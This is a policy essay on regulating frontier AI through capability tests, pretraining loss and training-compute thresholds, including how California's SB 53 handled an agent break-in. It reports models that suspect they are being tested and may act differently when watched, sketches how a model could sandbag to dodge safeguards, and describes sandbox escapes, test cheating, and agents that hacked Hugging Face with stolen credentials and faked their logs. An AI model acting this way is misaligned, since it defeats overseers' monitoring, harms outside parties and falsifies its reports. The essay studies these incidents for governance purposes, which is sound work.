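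A suspicion of this kind does not prove that the model behaved differently because of it, but testers have too few runs without it for comparison. In 500 runs at that rate, only 20 would lack the suspicion. If the model misbehaves 3% of the time when it suspects nothing, there is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that those 20 runs contain no misbehaviour. Testers therefore cannot tell whether a model that meets the pass mark is safe or just careful when it thinks someone is watching.

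Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a model could do badly on purpose. Suppose stricter safeguards apply at a score of 50% and a model can solve 70% of the tasks. If it deliberately fails a third of those, it scores about 47% and avoids the safeguards. The 96% figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 did this, but it does show that the model often had the suspicion this strategy would require. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same research, adds that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were being monitored.

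Scores can also be too high when models cheat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cyber test that researchers had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to reach the testing system by writing and running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The researchers treat the cheating they detected as a minimum because their monitor may have missed some.

Testers could once rely more on a model's written reasoning to catch both problems. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model AISI had tested, the figure was about six minutes. In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped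 without an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The testers had turned off its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the team had expected, so this is another forecast that was too slow. Rost argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that disclosure stops being a remedy at this point. A court can order a company to reveal a secret formula, but an inspector with access to all of a model's weights and training records still would not know how the model behaves when it believes no one is testing it.

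### Pretraining loss as a middle measure

OpenAI has proposed pretraining loss as a measure that developers can take before any of these tests. Unlike a FLOP count, it depends on what a model has learned, but it does not require anyone to choose a dangerous task or ask the model to perform it.

The calculation uses text that the model did not see in training. A model reads it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the loss is

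L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Perplexity expresses the loss L as e^L. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, or a perplexity of about 2.1, so on average it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to compress a very large amount of data, which is mathematically equivalent to learning to predict it. On 22 November 2026, he published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed "common limits", under which developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's checks on written reasoning. He expected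 new transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be.

That last admission is the best argument for the proposal, since a limit on loss, like an input rule, would cover abilities that nobody has thought to test for. But the time such a limit would allow depends heavily on the trend. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, 0.156 a year, later models would enter Pachocki's range after two and a half months and leave it after four. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, they would have taken about a year and a half to reach it.

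Outsiders would also have trouble comparing companies. OpenAI measures loss on a small sample of its own code, which others cannot check. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 90, but if one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to agree on a common text.

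On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The figures below, as reproduced in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), compare OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

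| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, in Anthropic's own data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A regulator watching only loss would have seen very little change for most of the period when reasoning models arrived.

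Kaplan's second drawback is a case of Goodhart's law. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing how training winds down, or by training partly towards another objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't choose products by their pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. It would lose more by making a model look worse on broad capability tests, because it would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

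The third is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to take smaller base models and apply much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous, because intense optimisation magnifies any mistake in how a task rewards the model. He cites misbehaviour scores for four models given the same later training. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Claude Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so its good score may partly reflect the problem that AISI found in Mythos 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He concedes that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning, which is Pachocki's main worry, but expects monitor models to improve as well.

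The first drawback seems the most damaging to a limit based on loss alone, because it rests on existing models and not on what companies might do under a rule. It matters much less if loss is only an early warning. Before beginning reinforcement learning, developers would see from a sudden fall in loss that a stronger base model is coming, and a high loss would not count as proof of safety. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning, alongside capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also considers loss a better guide to capability than total training compute, since most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

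### The case for measuring capability anyway

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 also supports the case for capability thresholds. Harm comes from what a model can do, and tests of the finished models rank o3 above GPT-4.5 regardless of what mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference produced the difference. A rule based on any one of those inputs would need correcting whenever developers changed the mixture.

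A measured threshold also doesn't require anyone to predict when an ability will arrive. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on AI tests, notes that commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we must do that" suit people with very different beliefs about the speed of progress. Someone who expects a dangerous ability next year can sign the same commitment as someone who expects it in 2040. A rule triggered by a 50% score on ARC-AGI-3 would have taken effect in 2026, even if its drafters had expected that score to take a decade. The foundation adds that the approach relies on accurate tests, which is now the weaker part of the argument.

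Anthropic's experience supports the defence more than its retreat from pausing might suggest. It built the ASL-3 safeguards because its policy required them, and it could afford them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish one. Although its biology tests were ambiguous, Anthropic applied the safeguards when it could no longer rule the danger out. A law could adopt the same default by requiring developers to show that a model falls below the threshold, instead of requiring the regulator to show that the model exceeds it. The drawback is that as tests become less able to rule out danger, more and more harmless models will have to carry the strictest safeguards.

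Timing is harder to fix, because a threshold that applies only at release does not cover models a company uses internally. By November 2026, Anthropic was using an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with access similar to an employee's, who could examine such models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, so that the testers have time to finish.

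## Training compute as a legal trigger

Embedded evaluators and waiting periods help only once somebody has decided which companies and models need them. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly based that decision on training compute, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Their laws had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

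### Counting the FLOP in a training run

The usual estimate needs two quantities, the number of parameters in the model (another name for its weights) and the number of tokens it learns from. A dense model uses every parameter on every token. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore

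C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a quarter of California's threshold of 10²⁶. A model of the same size would reach California's threshold at about 83 trillion tokens.

An inspector can check the declared figure against the hardware. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 20,000 chips would do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish the example run in about 35 days. If the company's records show that the cluster spent 100 days training the model, the declared figure is probably too low.

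Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so N in the formula counts only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. A dense model with the same total number of parameters and the same data would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

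Engineers also often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which can raise the actual work from 6 to as much as 8 operations per parameter per token. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula could then take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the chips. Such a run would cross the European threshold only if the regulator counts the repeated work.

### What reinforcement learning and reused models add

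Reinforcement learning uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token when the model writes out its attempts at a task, and another 6 when it learns from them. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems, with 20,000 tokens in each attempt. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, those 1.28 trillion tokens add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the pretraining compute. Ten times as many problems would add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and bring the total to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

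A developer could report much less compute by classifying the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning as inference and leaving them out. If the model learns from only one attempt in eight, the learning accounts for just over a quarter of the compute. California's law counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original training run. The EU AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, also mention generating synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model.

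Distillation is harder to count sensibly. Suppose the same model writes 2 trillion tokens to teach a smaller model with 20 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP and generating the tokens takes 8 × 10²³, for a total of about 10²⁴. That total excludes the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher, although much of the student's ability comes from that run. An early version of New York's law included a provision for this. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost about $100 million to train, and also smaller ones that cost at least $5 million to build.

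Reuse raises a similar problem inside one company. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a base model and makes three products from it, each with a further 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The developer has used a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each product counts as 9 × 10²⁵ and none crosses California's threshold. If the developer had applied the three rounds to one model in succession, that model would have crossed it.

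When a company modifies another developer's model, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat that company as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so the original developer usually keeps the provider's duties.

### The thresholds in Europe and three American states

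| Law | Threshold | Main duties | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | The Commission can amend it |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents | The legislature must amend the law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | The legislature must amend the law |

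Illinois has also enacted a law. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states require some combination of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the National Law Review, they must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

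Under the European law, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on grounds such as its abilities or number of users. A threshold set too low or too high therefore does less harm in the European law than in California's.

California's legislature had considered giving officials more freedom. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold by regulation, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An early draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. The Department of Technology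 now reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

That could be slow, because California bills usually take effect the following January unless they have an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A recommendation made in January 2027 might not change the threshold until January 2028. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third in that year, the new threshold would be three times too high when it took effect.

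### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models worked in a sandbox connected to the outside only through a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. By OpenAI's account, the models reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

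Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. The models in that test included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR later investigated and found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board, 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

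At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law has a threshold for training compute and a separate one in its definition of a critical safety incident. The hack fell short of the second, regardless of how much compute was used to train the models.

The definition has four categories. One covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and another covers loss of control of a model, but both apply only if someone dies or is injured. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked a stranger's servers, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

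The last category comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it requires no injury. But the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and had not asked the agents to fake their logs. A spokesperson for the state's emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every security breach.

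If California had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵, or even to zero, the same four categories would have applied and OpenAI would still have owed the state no report. Compute can determine which developers have duties, but legislators must separately decide what those duties are, and California's chose to require reports only after injuries or enormous losses.

The history of SB 1047 supports this reading. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident. That bill also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, along with a cost test. But its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one died.

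Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest models could "give the public a false sense of security". He later signed SB 53, which has the same FLOP threshold and weaker reporting requirements.

The omission also undermined the purpose of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law was meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy by trusting companies to manage their risks and letting the state verify what they report. The public learned of the break-in from the two companies involved, and outside investigators could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The investigators' access covered 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

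By late August, OpenAI itself was asking California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state published its proposals on 18 November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as before release, and emergency powers to shut a model down (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). It also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, which would make the 10²⁶ threshold less important.

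### Anthropic's models below the line

The compute threshold can also exclude highly capable models. Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that. These include some of the most capable models on sale.

If Anthropic has trained even one model above the law's compute threshold, it is a frontier developer and the law applies to it. But every category of critical safety incident concerns a frontier model. If a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold, caused a disaster, Anthropic would have no duty to report it under that definition, however many people died. The duty to publish a transparency report before release also applies only to frontier models.

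The same gap might exist at OpenAI, which does not usually publish its models' training compute. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed, and she said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If she meant the compute threshold, she was probably wrong about at least one company. Epoch AI had estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Elon Musk's xAI released that model two months before Newsom signed the bill.

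President Biden's administration set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in 2023, when the largest known models had used a few times 10²⁵. It intended the threshold to cover the next generation of models, and several developers later trained larger ones. But although Anthropic's later models became far more capable than any from 2023, most stayed below the threshold because better methods and more reinforcement learning reduced the compute they needed.

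A developer might also stay below the threshold on purpose. Brookings notes that critics of SB 53 worry its thresholds encourage this. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train on 6% fewer tokens and finish just under 10²⁶, with almost no loss of capability. McCandlish's figure is not evidence that Anthropic did this, and Anthropic has argued for a lower threshold.

The proposed federal law would apply from 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the threshold used in Europe. On 30 November, David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that this would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. He estimated that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Developers of much less capable systems could therefore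 face rules written for the most advanced ones.

Sacks is right that a fixed cost weighs more on small developers. At 40% of an H100's full speed and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A threshold at that level would not cover hobbyists or most university groups, but it could cover a start-up. If compliance costs $1 million a year for a company of any size, it adds 7% to the cost of a single 10²⁵ run but less than 0.1% to the cost of a 10²⁷ run, which is about $1.4 billion at the same prices. A revenue test, like the one California already uses for its heavier duties, could exempt many small developers without exempting Anthropic.

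His figure of 10²⁷ also fits poorly with McCandlish's, though both can be true, since "most" allows for a few very large models and other companies may train bigger ones. But if leading models range from below 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, how close a developer comes to the largest training run is a poor guide to how capable its models are. Raising the threshold towards 10²⁷ to exempt small companies would also exempt most of Anthropic's recent releases.

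### How many models cross, and thresholds that move

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 paper by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models these laws would cover. Kumar and Manning extended trends in the compute available for AI, the share used for training, and how developers divide that share among models of different sizes. By the end of 2028, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶, with 90% confidence in each range. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

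Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. The count would have to double every one to two years to reach Kumar and Manning's range, which would put it between 50 and 80 at the end of 2026. That growth is plausible because a run of this size costs less each year.

The forecast for the number of models above 10²⁶ looks less reliable. Anthropic is one of the few companies that could have added many models to that count, and in 2026 it mostly did not. If other leading developers also get more from reinforcement learning and better data, the count could stay well below the forecast while the number of dangerous models grows. The count is also uncertain because outsiders have to estimate most entries. Anthropic did not give even an approximate figure for its 2026 models until the year was nearly over.

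If the forecast for 10²⁵ is right, an agency that examines each model closely will soon have too many to examine. Kumar and Manning therefore also looked at a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far:

threshold = largest run so far / 10.

The median forecast was that this threshold would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. That steady workload would suit a regulator with a fixed staff, and legislators would not have to amend the statute as training runs grow.

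Even if the workload stays steady, the level of safety may not. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fourfold each year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. A new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be covered at first but not two years later, although it could do at least as much damage and more people could afford to build it. A relative threshold suits duties that concern the leading developers, such as warning the government about new abilities. It is a poor fit for rules against weapons assistance, because training a larger model does not make a weapon less deadly.

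Tying the threshold to the largest training run also lets the largest developer affect which others are covered. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and the law would no longer cover most of its rivals. Developers could not be sure before a run whether the law would cover them, and if the largest run were secret or foreign, the regulator might not know what the threshold was.

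The relative threshold could also miss models that matter. If Sacks is right that the largest models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of ten puts the threshold at 10²⁶, the same as California's, and given McCandlish's statement, it would miss the same Claude models. A factor of a hundred would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and catch many more of them, but it would lose much of the idea's appeal, which was that it covered a small, steady number of models.

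### Whether compute still works as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so governments that rely on a fixed compute threshold will probably miss the risks they care about. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, easily outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released in 2023. By the 6 × N × D formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Llama took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much.

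She also objected that governments had given little justification for 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that a single number ignores differences between kinds of model. A model trained on biological data may be dangerous at a scale that would be trivial for a chatbot. If governments keep compute thresholds, she would prefer that they make the thresholds relative and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

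GovAI's *Training Compute Thresholds*, written by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in the same year, accepts much of this and so recommends compute only as a first filter. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the line need only complete some paperwork and an evaluation. The paper also argues that because large amounts of compute are expensive, the filter leaves out most small developers without anyone having to examine them.

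Hooker's Falcon example does little to weaken this defence, because both models were far below every legal threshold and neither was among the most capable of its time. A filter needs the models that deserve a closer look to be above the threshold when their developers train them, but it does not need more compute to mean more ability across all models and years.

A filter can tolerate many false alarms, because the next stage removes them, but a model it misses may never be tested if the law doesn't require it. Evidence from 2026 shows that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP missed most of one leading developer's models for a whole year. Hooker's criticism is therefore much stronger against California's threshold of 10²⁶ than against Europe's of 10²⁵. It would apply to Europe's too if dangerous models came to need less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2024 DeepSeek trained V3, a highly capable model, with a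 third of that.

Heim and Koessler's argument favours a low threshold with light duties, since a false alarm then imposes little burden. California did the reverse for incident reports, setting a high compute threshold and then defining incidents so narrowly that the biggest one of the year fell outside the definition. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and left them to future legislation. The European Commission can designate such a model without a new law, though it first has to learn that the model exists and what it can do.

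## Why a given capability needs less computing power each year

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 by adding reinforcement learning to its V3 model. Epoch AI estimates that this took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute in total, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's original GPT-4, a weaker model from 2023. V3 alone, released 21 months after GPT-4, was at least as capable and used about a sixth of the compute. That is a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year, and the reduction at equal ability was larger because V3 was the better model.

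### How researchers measure the saving

Researchers compare many pairs of models because a single pair is weak evidence. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the saving as a "compute-equivalent gain". If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, the gain is f.

The usual way to estimate it is to fit one curve to models from different years. In a simplified form, the curve is

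loss = E + A / (C × aᵗ)^α,

where C is training compute, t is the year of publication and E is the loss that no model can get below. The researcher chooses A, α and a to fit the data. Two models have the same loss when C × aᵗ is the same for both, so each year that passes divides the compute requirement by a.

Ho and colleagues fitted a more detailed curve to hundreds of language models in 2024 and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rounds their result to threefold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Even these figures may be too high, because the developers with the best methods also tended to have the most compute, so some of the gains attributed to methods may have come from scale.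 Gundlach and colleagues cite one critic who thinks that correcting for this could cut the total about tenfold, which would still leave a twofold reduction each year.

Researchers can also estimate the savings without the curve, by looking for finished models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this and found yearly savings from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because it had so few models to compare. The highest of the commonly cited estimates, about 60-fold a year, also comes from comparing finished models.

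The gap between 3 and 60 arises partly because researchers hold different measures of capability equal. Loss reflects pretraining, while a finished model's test scores also reflect fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses by Kaplan's figures, so a study of loss would find almost no progress between them, while a study of test scores would find a great deal. The direct comparisons also pick out the model that reached each level with the least computing power, whereas a fitted curve averages over well-made and badly made models.

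Short intervals between releases can also distort estimates of the yearly rate. If a model appears one month after its rival and needs a fifth of the compute, extrapolating to a full year gives a 5¹²-fold reduction, or about 244 million-fold. That figure is clearly implausible, but smaller errors of the same kind can inflate an estimate based on a few models released close together.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the saving also depends on the size of the training run, which is another reason to distrust any single rate. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than twofold. Together with the switch from an older design called the LSTM, they saved 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the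 separate savings. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, reaching 29-fold at the harder of two loss targets. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they could explain a 3,360-fold saving. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from growing use of compute. Suppose a method's advantage rises with the cube root of compute, and developers use 4.1 times as much compute each year, as they did for notable models over this period. The measured saving in compute then grows 1.6-fold a year (the cube root of 4.1), even with no new ideas. A rule that stopped training runs from growing would also stop this part of the progress.

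Small developers can still gain substantially from better methods. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3. A developer using 10²⁴ FLOP counts as small under the law but works far above the scale at which transformers start to show an advantage.

None of these rates measures the fall in price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of running a model, so it also depends on chip prices, serving software and companies' pricing. It can fall while training compute rises. If a developer halves a model's parameters and trains it on four times as many tokens, training takes twice the compute, but generating each token of an answer takes half as much. If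 the training compute needed for a capability fell threefold a year, a regulator who lowered a compute threshold 13-fold a year would have it about 19 times too low after two years.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they reviewed internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

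Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

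If capability growth sped up but training compute growth did not, better methods must have contributed more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and the savings from better methods. Because compute growth stays the same, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If the compute needed for a given capability had been falling threefold a year, it would now fall 16- to 27-fold a year (3²·⁵ to 3³). In the earlier example, where the rule starts with a hundredfold margin and the largest unmonitored budget grows by half each year, the rule would last 1.2 to 1.5 years instead of 3.1.

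That calculation adds an assumption to an uncertain estimate, and it applies only to someone who has Anthropic's methods. There is also a less alarming explanation for the faster pace. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's models sped up by the same amount in late 2025. METR may therefore have measured the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this some support, finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. It thinks AI explains why the faster pace has continued, but Anthropic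 redacted the reasons.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the 80% on different grounds. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵.

If AI triples the effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples its research compute, progress becomes three times as fast. When Tadepalli counts the extra compute separately, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. That share depends partly on the accounting, because AI's help was the reason to buy the compute. The distinction still matters to a regulator, who can count the chips used for experiments but not ideas.

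### What a rising rate does to a threshold

If the annual efficiency gain rose only once, for instance from threefold to tenfold, a regulator needs to make one large correction to the compute threshold and lower it in bigger steps afterwards. If the gain keeps rising, even a regulator who measures it accurately every year will fall behind.

Suppose the compute requirement falls 3-fold in the first year, 9-fold in the second and 81-fold in the third, so the speed of progress doubles each year. Each January, the regulator resets the threshold to the correct level and schedules it to fall over the coming year at the previous year's rate. The threshold is 3 times too high by the end of the second year and 9 times too high by the end of the third. More frequent reviews or a wider safety margin would help, but both become more burdensome as the rate climbs.

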